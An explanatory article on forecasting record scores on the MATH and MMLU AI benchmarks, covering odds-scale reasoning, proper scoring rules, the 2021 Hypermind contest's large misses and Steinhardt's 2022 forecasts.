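# Forecasting AI benchmark scores as they approach the maximum

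## What a benchmark score measures and how it is forecast

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the percentage that each system answers correctly. Because the items stay the same while the systems change, people who want to predict AI progress often forecast the best score on a benchmark by a given date. When that date arrives, anyone can compare the result with the probabilities that forecasters stated in advance. These forecasts have an upper limit because a percentage score cannot exceed 100. On several benchmarks, AI systems have risen from near the bottom of the scale to near the top within a few years.

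### MATH and MMLU

Two benchmarks have drawn an unusual number of public forecasts since 2021. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, MATH, which has 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects (prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus), and each is rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty relative to its subject. In one problem, the solver must count the different pairs Tom can pick from six marbles, of which three are yellow and look alike and the others are red, green and blue. The answer is 7. The problems are not multiple choice. A program compares the system's final answer with the stored one, allowing for differences of notation such as 0.5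 and 1/2.

The language models of early 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The lowest score came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that saw eight solved examples first, and the highest came from a smaller GPT-2 model that the researchers had trained on a large stock of mathematics exercises. The GPT-2 model solved about 15% of the level 1 problems and about 4% of those at level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend of score against model size and calculated that, if methods stayed the same, a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40%, compared with 1.75 × 10^11 in the largest GPT-3. They concluded that large gains would have to come from new algorithms.

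Six university students tried 20 of the test problems, with an hour to finish and all calculations done by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, as did one other student, and the remaining three solved between 13 and 15. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well people do on the benchmark.

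MMLU is broader and slightly older. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a set of 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions, 14,079 of which form the test set. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and many come from free practice material for examinations such as the US medical licensing exam. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other question-answering sets, scored 48.9%. Crowdworkers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile test-taker's score where an examination had published one and an educated guess where it had not.

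### The limits on a score

A system that picks at random among four options scores about 25% on MMLU. This is the benchmark's chance floor, and the three smaller GPT-3 models all scored within about a point of it. On MATH, where the system must produce the answer itself, the floor is close to zero. The launch scores of the two benchmarks are therefore closer than they look. If GPT-3 picked at random on every question it could not answer, its 43.9% on MMLU means it could answer about a quarter of the questions, since (43.9 − 25) / (100 − 25) is roughly 0.25.

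Forecasting questions usually concern the record score, also called the state of the art (SOTA), which is the best eligible score anyone has reported by a given date. Each question needs a rule for which scores are eligible. In *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, a result counts if a published paper or an official channel of an industry laboratory reports it by 30 June of the year being forecast. The model may remain private, but its developers must not have trained it specifically on MMLU data.

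A benchmark record cannot fall, so the record on the day of the forecast is the lowest possible result, and a forecaster wastes any probability placed below it. Records rise in jumps, when someone publishes a higher score, so a careful forecast leaves some probability for no change.

The upper limit on a benchmark score is the score ceiling, the highest score that correct work can reach. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance on MATH at "theoretically 100%" given enough time. The ceiling is below 100% when a benchmark has wrong answer keys, because a system that solves such an item correctly loses the point. A system can exceed an estimate of human performance, such as the 89.8% for experts on MMLU, so a forecaster who treats that figure as the limit will wrongly assign no probability to higher scores.

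A forecast can be too high by at most its distance from the current record, and too low by at most its distance from the maximum score. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, skilled forecasters in the 2021 contest expected a score of about 13% on MATH by mid-2022. The record at the time was 6.9%, so their forecast could be at most about 6 points too high or 87 points too low. The result was 50%. Once the record is 90%, a forecast at or above it can be at most 10 points too low. Errors in percentage points therefore shrink near the maximum even if forecasters haven't become more skilled.

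Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU partly because earlier tests had stopped being useful so quickly. Systems passed the human level on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and they essentially matched people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about a year after its release. A benchmark can still separate systems that score well above the human level, so matching people does not in itself mean the benchmark is saturated.

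### The odds scale

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress near either end of the scale. A common remedy is to convert the share correct, p, into odds, p/(1 − p), and to take the logarithm:

log(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a score is the logarithm of its odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5. Going from 95% to 97.5% about doubles them, from 19 to 39, because the share of wrong answers halves. The 2.5-point rise near the top is therefore larger on the logit scale than the 10-point rise in the middle. Small gaps between low scores can also be large on this scale. The best early model scored 15% on the easiest MATH problems and 4% on the hardest, a gap of only 11 points, but its odds of success differed by a factor of about four.

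Whether progress appears to slow depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the odds of a correct answer double every six months, starting from a score of 50%. The score then rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The gain in each six-month period falls from 17 points to 3, even though the odds keep doubling at the same rate. Extending the early gains in points soon produces a forecast above 100%, while the shrinking gains may lead a forecaster to conclude that the field is running out of ideas.

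Only data can show whether real scores follow a straight line on the odds scale. They would if all items were equally hard and each step in a system's ability multiplied the odds of solving one by the same factor. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and a wide spread of difficulty makes the score climb more slowly because each step in ability makes only some of the items solvable. The formula also assumes a ceiling of 100%. If the true ceiling is 98%, the odds should be the score divided by the points remaining below 98%. A rise from 95% to 97.5% then multiplies the odds by about six and leaves half a point to gain.

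### Forecasts as probabilities

A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all possible results, so it shows how sure the forecaster is, which a single predicted number does not. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance to a record below 62%, a 50% chance to one below 70% and a 95% chance to one below 80%. Her median is 70%, the value with half of her probability on each side, and her 90% interval runs from 62% to 80%. Her upper tail is the probability she gives to results far above the median. The percentile of the actual result is the share of her probability that lay below it, so a record of 80% would be at her 95th percentile.

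A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. Her 90% intervals contain the result about nine times in ten, and about a tenth of results fall below her 10th percentile, another tenth between her 10th and 20th, and so on. Calibration alone takes little skill, since an interval from 0% to 100% contains the result on any benchmark. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) describes the goal as making forecast distributions as sharp, or concentrated, as calibration allows.

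Checking calibration requires many results, preferably independent ones. MATH and MMLU results from the same year are a poor sample because one strong new model can raise both records, causing two forecasts to miss for the same reason.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a distribution and a result into one number. The rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score than the one she expects from reporting what she believes. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened is not proper, because it can reward overconfidence. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 70%, and 0.70 if she claims to be certain that it will happen. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews many proper rules, two of which matter most here.

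The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result, or of the probability density if the quantity is continuous. Lower scores are better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* reverses the sign, so higher scores are better there, and a forecaster who gave 0% to the actual result receives minus infinity.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes in the whole distribution:

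CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result at or below x, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the result is at or below x and 0 otherwise. For every threshold x, the formula squares the difference between the forecast and the truth for the question "will the record be x or lower?", then adds up the squares over all thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS is in the same units as the forecast quantity, here percentage points, and that it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

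Suppose the record can only be 50%, 60%, 70% or 80%. Ada is confident and gives these values probabilities of 10%, 80%, 9% and 1%. Ben gives them 20%, 40%, 25% and 15%.

| | Log score if the record is 60% | CRPS if 60% | Log score if 80% | CRPS if 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.22 | 0.2 | 4.61 | 18.0 |
| Ben | 0.92 | 2.2 | 1.90 | 11.2 |

For thresholds between 50% and 60%, Ada had put 0.10 of her probability at or below the threshold. She had put 0.90 there for thresholds between 60% and 70%, and 0.99 for those between 70% and 80%. The right figure in all three ranges was 0, so her errors were 0.10, 0.90 and 0.99. Their squares add up to 1.80, and multiplying by the 10-point width of each range gives her 18.0.

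Both rules favour Ada when the record is 60% and Ben when it is 80%, but they differ in how heavily they penalise giving the true result very little probability. Suppose the record is 80%, and Ada had given that result one chance in a thousand instead of one in a hundred and moved the difference to 70%. Her log score would have risen from 4.61 to 6.91, but her CRPS only from 18.0 to 18.2. If she had given 80% no chance at all, her log score would have been infinite, and her average would have stayed infinite however well she forecast afterwards. The log score grows without limit as the probability on the truth shrinks, whereas the CRPS depends mainly on how far from the truth the forecaster put her probability. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains that far out in the tail the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance, and that whether a missed forecast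 deserves an extreme penalty depends on the use. For a bell-shaped forecast, the log penalty grows with the square of the distance, so *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) describes the log score as more sensitive to outliers than the CRPS.

The log score and the CRPS also penalise errors in width differently. In a simulation in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), forecasts that are too narrow score far worse under the log score than forecasts that are too wide. A bell-shaped forecast with the right centre loses 0.81 on average under the log score if it is half the correct width, but only 0.32 if it is twice the correct width. Under the CRPS, the double-width forecast loses about twice as much as the half-width one. A forecaster who fears a surprise therefore has more reason to widen her distribution under the log score.

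Near the ceiling, which of two forecasts is closer can depend on the scale used to measure the error. Suppose one person predicts a record score of exactly 90%, another predicts exactly 98%, and the record turns out to be 95%. The second forecast is closer in percentage points (an error of 3 against 5), but the first is closer in log-odds (0.75 against 0.95). The CRPS of a one-number forecast is the size of its error, so its ranking of the two forecasts also reverses when the scale changes. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that smooth changes of scale do not affect how the log score ranks forecasts, and recommends including it in every evaluation for that reason. However, the log score gives no credit for probability placed close to the result but not on it.

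No scoring rule fully removes the difficulty. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that average scores cannot be used to establish whether a forecaster has the tails of a distribution right. This is a problem for benchmark forecasts because the large surprises of 2022 fell in the upper tail.

### Three ways to miss

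Suppose a forecaster predicts a record benchmark score with a normal distribution that has a median of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and the actual record is 75%. That result is above her 99th percentile. If she had kept the median but doubled the standard deviation, the result would have been at about the 93rd percentile, inside her 90% interval. If she had kept the standard deviation but raised the median to 70%, it would have been at about the 84th. One result cannot show which correction she needed, but results from many questions can help distinguish them. If her medians are too low, results will fall in the upper half of her distributions too often. If her distributions are too narrow, too many results will fall outside her intervals on both sides.

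A mistaken belief about the highest achievable score can look like an error in a forecast's median or in its spread. A forecaster who believes that no system can score above 90% will set the median too low and put too little probability on higher scores. One who assumes that 100% is achievable on a benchmark with faulty items may put probability on scores that a system that answers correctly cannot earn. Assessing each forecast on MATH, MMLU and their successors therefore means estimating how much of the error came from the median, the width and shape of the distribution, and a mistaken ceiling.

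## The 2021 contest: MATH and MMLU one year ahead

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose research group had released MATH, commissioned a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probability forecasts. Forecasters could enter until the end of September. For each of four benchmarks, they gave a probability distribution for the record score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

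Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered two computer vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 requires a system to identify what people are doing with everyday objects in short video clips. The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 requires it to sort small pictures into ten classes after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels to cause mistakes. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes spread across the four dates, with more money for the later ones. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70.

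The table gives the central forecasts for June 2022 and the actual scores. The last column is the odds of a correct answer at the actual score divided by the odds at the forecast score, so 1 would mean a perfect forecast.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | 1.6 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | 1.1 |
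| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | 0.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed even 20% on MATH. The two vision results were towards the edges of the distributions, but the forecasters had given scores there a reasonable probability.

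If 90% intervals are calibrated and results are independent, at least two of four results will fall outside their intervals about 5% of the time. MATH and MMLU are not independent, so the two misses are weaker evidence of bad calibration than that 5% suggests. The forecasters' two large errors were both on tests of language models, and progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than they expected.

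The MMLU forecast failed early. In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) presented Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that scored 60.0% on MMLU, already above the forecast for June 2022. Three months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computation as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. The paper reports an MMLU score of 67.6%, 0.1 percentage points above the figure Steinhardt used. That score also exceeded the contest's 63.4% forecast for June 2023, 15 months early.

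### Comparing the two misses

Both forecasts were too low. The MATH error was 3.6 times as large as the MMLU error in percentage points and 4.4 times as large in log odds. At the forecast score of 12.7%, the odds of a correct answer on MATH are 0.127/0.873, or about 0.15. At the actual score of 50.3%, they are 1.01, which is 7.0 times as high. On MMLU, the odds rise from 1.33 at the forecast score to 2.08 at the actual score, a factor of 1.56. The natural logarithms of these two factors are 1.94 for MATH and 0.44 for MMLU.

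This comparison makes the MMLU forecast look slightly better than it was because it ignores the 25% that random guessing would score. If only points above that level count as correct, the forecast odds are 32.1/42.9 = 0.75 and the actual odds are 42.5/32.5 = 1.31, which is 1.75 times as high. The logarithmic error for MMLU grows from 0.44 to 0.56. The MATH error, which needs no such correction, is 3.5 times as large. On any of these scales, the MATH error was between 3.5 and 4.5 times the MMLU error.

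The ceiling had almost nothing to do with the surprise on either MATH or MMLU. A record of 50.3% leaves half of MATH unsolved, and if the highest reachable score were 95% instead of 100%, the ratio of odds would rise only from 7.0 to 7.3. Chinchilla's MMLU score was still 22 points below the estimate for human experts. The larger surprise came on MATH, where the record started near the bottom of the scale and there was the most room above the forecast.

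For MATH, the forecasters predicted 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so they expected the yearly gains in points to grow. Their path was fairly close to a straight line on the odds scale, with the odds rising from the record of 6.9% by factors of about 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and 2.4, or roughly doubling every year. The odds actually rose by a factor of almost 14 in the first year, nearly as much as the forecasters had expected by 2025. It was sensible to predict fairly steady growth on the odds scale, but the forecasters badly underestimated its speed.

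### A record on the day of the deadline

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

Lewkowycz and colleagues started from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, and trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. They showed it four solved problems and had it write out its reasoning before giving an answer. They then had it solve each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. Majority voting helps because wrong solutions tend to lead to many different answers, while correct ones lead to the same answer.

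PaLM scored 8.8%, hardly better than the much smaller GPT-2 model that held the record. The additional training raised the score to 33.6% with a single attempt per problem, and voting raised it to 50.3%. The training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about five, and voting doubled them again. Even the smallest Minerva model, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% with one attempt, which beat the contest forecast.

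PaLM's low score fits the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that increasing model size alone would do little to raise MATH scores. Minerva had no more parameters than PaLM but scored far higher because the methods had changed. A forecaster who extended the trend in model size would have predicted PaLM's score roughly but badly underestimated the record score.

The size and direction of the miss depended on Google's release date. Besides their own result, the highest published MATH score that Lewkowycz and colleagues listed was 6.9%. If Google had waited a day, that would have been the record on 30 June, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low. The same forecasters' next prediction would still have been too low, because they expected 21% by June 2023 and the record would have passed that on 1 July 2022.

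A record also depends on someone running the test and publishing the score. For comparison, Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available model, and it scored 19.1% on MATH. That was well above the contest forecast and higher than any score in their list of published results.

### Limits on the shape of a forecast

A forecast that allows both for no change and for a large jump needs a peak close to the current record and a long upper tail. Hypermind's interface made this difficult because it capped the standard deviation forecasters could enter, at levels that varied by question, and, unlike Metaculus, did not let them combine several curves into one forecast. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about the cap when he published his predictions in 2021, before anyone knew the results. He wrote that it made his forecasts and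 the crowd's much narrower than they should be, and that readers should mostly pay attention to his medians.

After the results came in, Lifland judged that Hypermind's interface limits had mattered more for MMLU than for MATH. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result if the interface had been freer, and that the same might hold for the crowd. On MATH, he had not used the largest standard deviation Hypermind allowed. He would probably have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined curves, but he was about 90% confident that the MATH result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

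In an invented example, Carla expects a MATH score of about 12% and enters a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 4 points. Dev agrees with her but thinks a new method might upset the trend, so he gives 85% of his weight to Carla's curve and spreads the other 15% evenly over scores from 10% to 80%. A weighted combination like this is called a mixture.

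A score of 50% is 9.5 standard deviations above Carla's mean. She gives a result that high or higher a probability of about 10^−21, which is zero for any practical purpose. Dev's bell curve adds nothing noticeable either, but three-sevenths of his evenly spread part lies between 50% and 80%:

0.15 × (80 − 50) / (80 − 10) = 0.064

He therefore gives 50% or more a chance of 6.4%, about one in sixteen, although his median is only 0.8 points higher than Carla's.

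| | Carla: one bell curve | Dev: mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| 90% interval | 5.4% to 18.6% | 5.7% to 56.7% |
| Chance of 50% or more | about 10^−21 | 6.4% |
| Log score if the result is 12% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Log score if the result is 50.3% | 48.1 | 6.1 |
| CRPS if the result is 12% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| CRPS if the result is 50.3% | 36.0 | 29.1 |

Lower scores are better on both rules. When the result is 12%, Dev does slightly worse than Carla because he moved some probability away from the peak. When it is 50.3%, he does far better on the log score and moderately better on the CRPS. A forecaster who considered only these two results possible would expect to do better with Dev's mixture if she thought the 50.3% result had more than about a 1 in 300 chance under the log score, or about a 1 in 12 chance under the CRPS. A contest that uses the log score therefore rewards people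 much more for allowing for unlikely jumps, provided that its interface lets them do so.

Carla could instead widen her single curve, but this works badly so near the bottom of the scale. With a standard deviation of 20 points, she would give a 2.9% chance to scores of 50% or more, but also a 40% chance to scores below the existing record of 6.9%, including a 27% chance to scores below zero. A bell curve is symmetric, so it cannot have a long tail on only one side. Raising the cap on the standard deviation would not have solved this problem by itself.

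In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland recommends adding wide, low-weight components to a forecast to account for unknown causes of surprise. He based this advice on his Metaculus record. When he forecast quantities, the results fell in the most surprising 5% of his distributions too often. His predictions about yes-or-no events did not have this problem, even when he gave probabilities below 5% or above 95%. His tails were too short even though Metaculus had a better interface that let him combine several distributions.

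People who forecast AI may often give intervals that are too narrow. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) analysed his readers' 90% intervals for developments in 2027 and 2030 and judged them probably overconfident, though it was too early to compare them with results.

### Poor forecasts or surprising progress

Steinhardt considered three possible faults in the contest: the prizes were small, the interface was restrictive, and the forecasters may not have been skilled enough. He thought all three plausible but still held that progress had been surprising. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), a talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, returned to the forecasting error and discussed what people should and should not conclude from it.

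The prizes were small. Steinhardt calculated that the average participant stood to earn about $20 per question. The average was lower for the 2022 questions, because the contest offered $3,000 for that year across six topics (the four benchmarks and two questions about computing power), or roughly $8 per person for each topic if they had equal shares. Lifland noted that forecasters hardly discussed their reasoning with one another, because they were competing for a fixed sum.

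To check whether better-paid forecasters would do better, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record and an interest in AI. The group used Elicit, a tool that did not limit the shape of the distribution, to forecast what the MATH record would be in 2026. Minerva scored 50.3% four years before that date. This was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast, which means they had given roughly a one-in-four chance to a higher score by 2026.

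This supports Steinhardt, but less strongly than it may seem. A result at the 75th percentile is ordinary, and the forecast was for 2026. Because a record cannot fall, Samotsvety should have put the chance of a score above 50.3% by June 2022 below 25%, but the forecast does not show whether that chance was 10% or 0.1%. Lifland was also a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may have shared some assumptions.

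Lifland's forecast makes it harder to blame the crowd for the error. He had expected slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU, and the MATH result was even further out in his distribution than in theirs. Yet he finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly better than average. Steinhardt had also expected less progress than the crowd. In 2021 he was surprised that anyone predicted more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted even less than he did. He had no forecasts from them to confirm this, but he recalled at least one person calling MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He later wrote that, in retrospect, the Hypermind participants seemed not to be especially good at questions about AI or not to have tried very hard, but that the AI specialists he had consulted were surprised too.

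In hindsight, there was evidence in 2021 for a longer upper tail. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that people had tried only a few models and methods on MATH when the contest began, so the low record was weak evidence of what was possible. He gave the example of LAMBADA, a test in which a system predicts the last word of a passage. Its score rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. Evans thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was saying so after the event. Lifland agreed that he had paid too little attention to how fast scores rise on new language benchmarks. He also thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models.

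None of this would have justified a median near 50%. One benchmark's 42-point rise in a year is a reason to give such a jump some probability, but not to expect it. The forecasters also couldn't have known the methods behind Minerva in detail, because some of them appeared only after entries closed. Lewkowycz and colleagues credit majority voting, for instance, to a paper from 2022. The clearest avoidable mistake on MATH was therefore giving too little probability to high scores. Dev's mixture would have put 50.3% at the 94th percentile, so a score that high would still have been a surprise, but one that should happen about once in sixteen forecasts.

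The MMLU miss looks more like an ordinary error in the median, made worse by the limit on the curve's width. The record reached the central forecast within about three months of the contest's close and passed it by a wide margin in March, so the result did not depend on one late jump. A somewhat higher median or wider curve would have put 67.5% inside the interval.

Lifland warned against generalizing from these two benchmarks. He cited an earlier analysis of Metaculus predictions about AI, which had found weak evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average question in that analysis, but not by enough to outweigh its overall result.

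## The July 2022 forecasts: how much slowdown to expect

In June 2022 the records stood at 50.3% on MATH and 67.5% on MMLU, and forecasters had to decide how much of the recent pace would last. On 17 July 2022 Steinhardt, who had underestimated progress himself, registered his own forecasts for 30 June 2023. He also published the reasoning behind them. The forecasts came out of a one-hour meeting in which his research group listed considerations, looked up figures, made first guesses, and revised them after discussion. A year later the MATH record was 69.6%, reported in *Let’s Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), and the MMLU record was 86.4%, set by OpenAI's GPT-4. Both results were fairly near the middle of Steinhardt's distributions.

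### MATH: the old pace and a list of improvements

The MATH record had risen from 6.9% on 5 March 2021 to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, a pace Steinhardt put at 2.9 points a month. Another year at that pace would have added 34.8 points and brought the record to 85.1%. He thought some slowdown was almost certain, because scores on other benchmarks had often risen quickly soon after release and then slowly. One had gone from 67% to 86% within two months and then taken another four to pass 90%. But he also saw many improvements that hadn't been tried, so he guessed that the MATH record would rise at 60% of its earlier pace. His forecast was therefore 50.3 + 0.6 × 34.8, or about 71%.

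He also worked out where the gains might come from. Minerva chose among its attempts at a problem by majority vote. The version with 62 billion parameters reached the right answer by correct reasoning at least once in 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems, about 25 points above its score with voting. A better way of choosing could therefore raise the score considerably even if the attempts got no better. The Chinchilla results also suggested that PaLM, the model Minerva was built on, had trained on too little text for its size. The group estimated that calculation errors caused about 30% of Minerva's remaining mistakes, which lowered its score by about 15 points, and thought most of these errors would be easy to fix. On the other hand, the unsolved problems were harder than the solved ones, and Minerva had probably already used most of the mathematical text on the web.

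The table gives the gains Steinhardt thought possible, in percentage points, and his estimate a year later of what each source had contributed to the 69.6%.

| Source of improvement | Guess in July 2022 | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among attempts than majority vote | easily 8, at most 25 | none that counted |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
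| A model with a better balance of size and training text | 4, if someone built it | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if someone built it | 5 |
| More general training text | not on the list | 2 |

If Google or another large organisation tried to improve the score, Steinhardt expected a gain of 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28. The median was again 71%. The agreement between the two methods supports the forecast less than it seems to, because he had the list in mind when he settled on 60%.

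Both estimates assumed that someone would publish a better result. To estimate the chance that nobody would, Steinhardt counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across many tasks, a rate of about 1.7 a year. If such models appear independently at a constant rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^−1.7, or 18%. For papers aimed at mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two chances gives 6%. He doubled this to 12% because both kinds of work are likely to be quiet in the same years, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH or use Minerva's methods.

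Steinhardt's first combined forecast had a median of 71%. He then looked at Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which had opened on 4 July, four days after Google released Minerva. The forecasters there had a median of 74% and gave a 25% chance of a score above 83%. Steinhardt moved his forecast towards theirs, to a median of 73%. His final forecast gave a 10% chance that the record would be below 55%, a 33% chance that it would be below 66%, an 80% chance that it would be below 84% and a 90% chance that it would be below 90%.

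Interpolation shows where the result fell in this forecast. If the probability between two stated percentiles is spread evenly, 69.6% lies 3.6 points into the 7-point stretch between 66% and 73%, which holds 17% of the probability:

33 + 17 × 3.6 / 7 = 41.7

Steinhardt, using his full curve, put the result at his 41st percentile.

### MMLU: a head start from existing models

Progress on MMLU had been steadier, so Steinhardt relied more on the trend, though the rate depended on the period he measured. Among models that had seen at most a few example questions, the record had risen by about 0.8 points a month from October 2020 to December 2021, and by 2.5 points a month from then until March 2022. He settled on 1.2 points a month. Because MMLU already seemed past its early rapid gains, he expected 75% of that pace instead of 60%, for a gain of 10.8 points over the year.

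Steinhardt added those points to 74.2% rather than to the record of 67.5%. Minerva had scored 75.0% on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57, while Chinchilla had scored only 54.9% on them. A model that matched Minerva in those subjects and Chinchilla in the rest would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points and reach 74.2%. Minerva belonged to Google and Chinchilla to DeepMind, and nobody had built a model that combined their strengths. Steinhardt put the chance that someone would do so within the year at about 65%, but he still started from 74.2% because the methods already existed.

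Adding 10.8 points to 74.2% gave a forecast of 85%. An estimate based on specific improvements gave 79.2%, and assuming a year with no slowdown gave 89%. Steinhardt leaned towards 83%, but lowered this to 82% because he saw an 18% chance that no leading language model would appear. In that case, he expected the record to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%. His final forecast gave an 18% chance of a record below 74%, 25% below 77%, 50% below 82% and 75% below 89%. The result was 86.4%. Linear interpolation between 82% and 89% puts this at percentile 50 + 25 × 4.4/7 = 65.7, which agrees with the 66th percentile that Steinhardt reported.

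He added 6.7 points to the starting score for an imagined combination of existing ideas, which more than made up for the 3.6 points he deducted for a slowdown. From the actual record of 67.5%, his slowed trend would have reached only 78.3%, and the full trend 81.9%. He may have counted some progress twice, since the past trend already included gains from combining earlier ideas. But the record did lag behind what researchers knew how to do. By October 2022 Google's Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2%, though with a different method from the one he had imagined.

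### Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind

The Hypermind contest was still running, and its forecasters had also revised their predictions after the surprising results in June. The table gives their median forecasts for June 2023 at the time Steinhardt published his own.

| | Record in June 2022 | Hypermind | Steinhardt | Metaculus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3% | 64.1% | 73% | 74% | 69.6% |
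| MMLU | 67.5% | 72.5% | 82% | close to Steinhardt's | 86.4% |

On MATH, Hypermind's median was 5.5 points too low, Steinhardt's was 3.4 too high and Metaculus' was 4.4 too high. Steinhardt thought Hypermind had arguably done best on MATH, because its distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. On MMLU, Hypermind's median was 13.9 points too low, and the result fell far outside its distribution for the second year running. The Hypermind forecasters had less excuse than the others, since they could revise their forecasts until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt published his reasoning.

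Steinhardt had said in advance that the Hypermind forecasters' MMLU median, in particular, was too low, because it was below the 74.2% that a combination of two existing models would score. The forecasters may have gone wrong by raising their estimate to match the new record while barely changing how fast they expected scores to improve. In 2021, they expected MMLU scores to rise by 6.3 points between June 2022 and June 2023. After the record beat their forecast by 10 points, they expected a rise of 5 points over the same period. Flan-PaLM passed their new median in October 2022.

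One participant suspected that traders on Hypermind were less informed than forecasters elsewhere, and that the site's display of current scores led uninformed traders to make low forecasts. The same person had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before it became public. Forecasters who were still extrapolating could not benefit from such knowledge unless someone broke a confidence.

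Steinhardt ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and considered both well calibrated. Two results can't establish calibration, because a forecaster with distributions twice as wide would also have looked well calibrated. The comparison with Hypermind is more informative, since all the forecasters answered the same two questions.

On MMLU, he was mostly right for the reasons he had published. He had expected the gains to come from general improvements in language models, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% after seeing five example questions, without special training, step-by-step reasoning or a search through outside text. On MATH, his overall forecast was more accurate than his reasons for it. He had hoped for more mathematical training, but Lightman and colleagues trained their model on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

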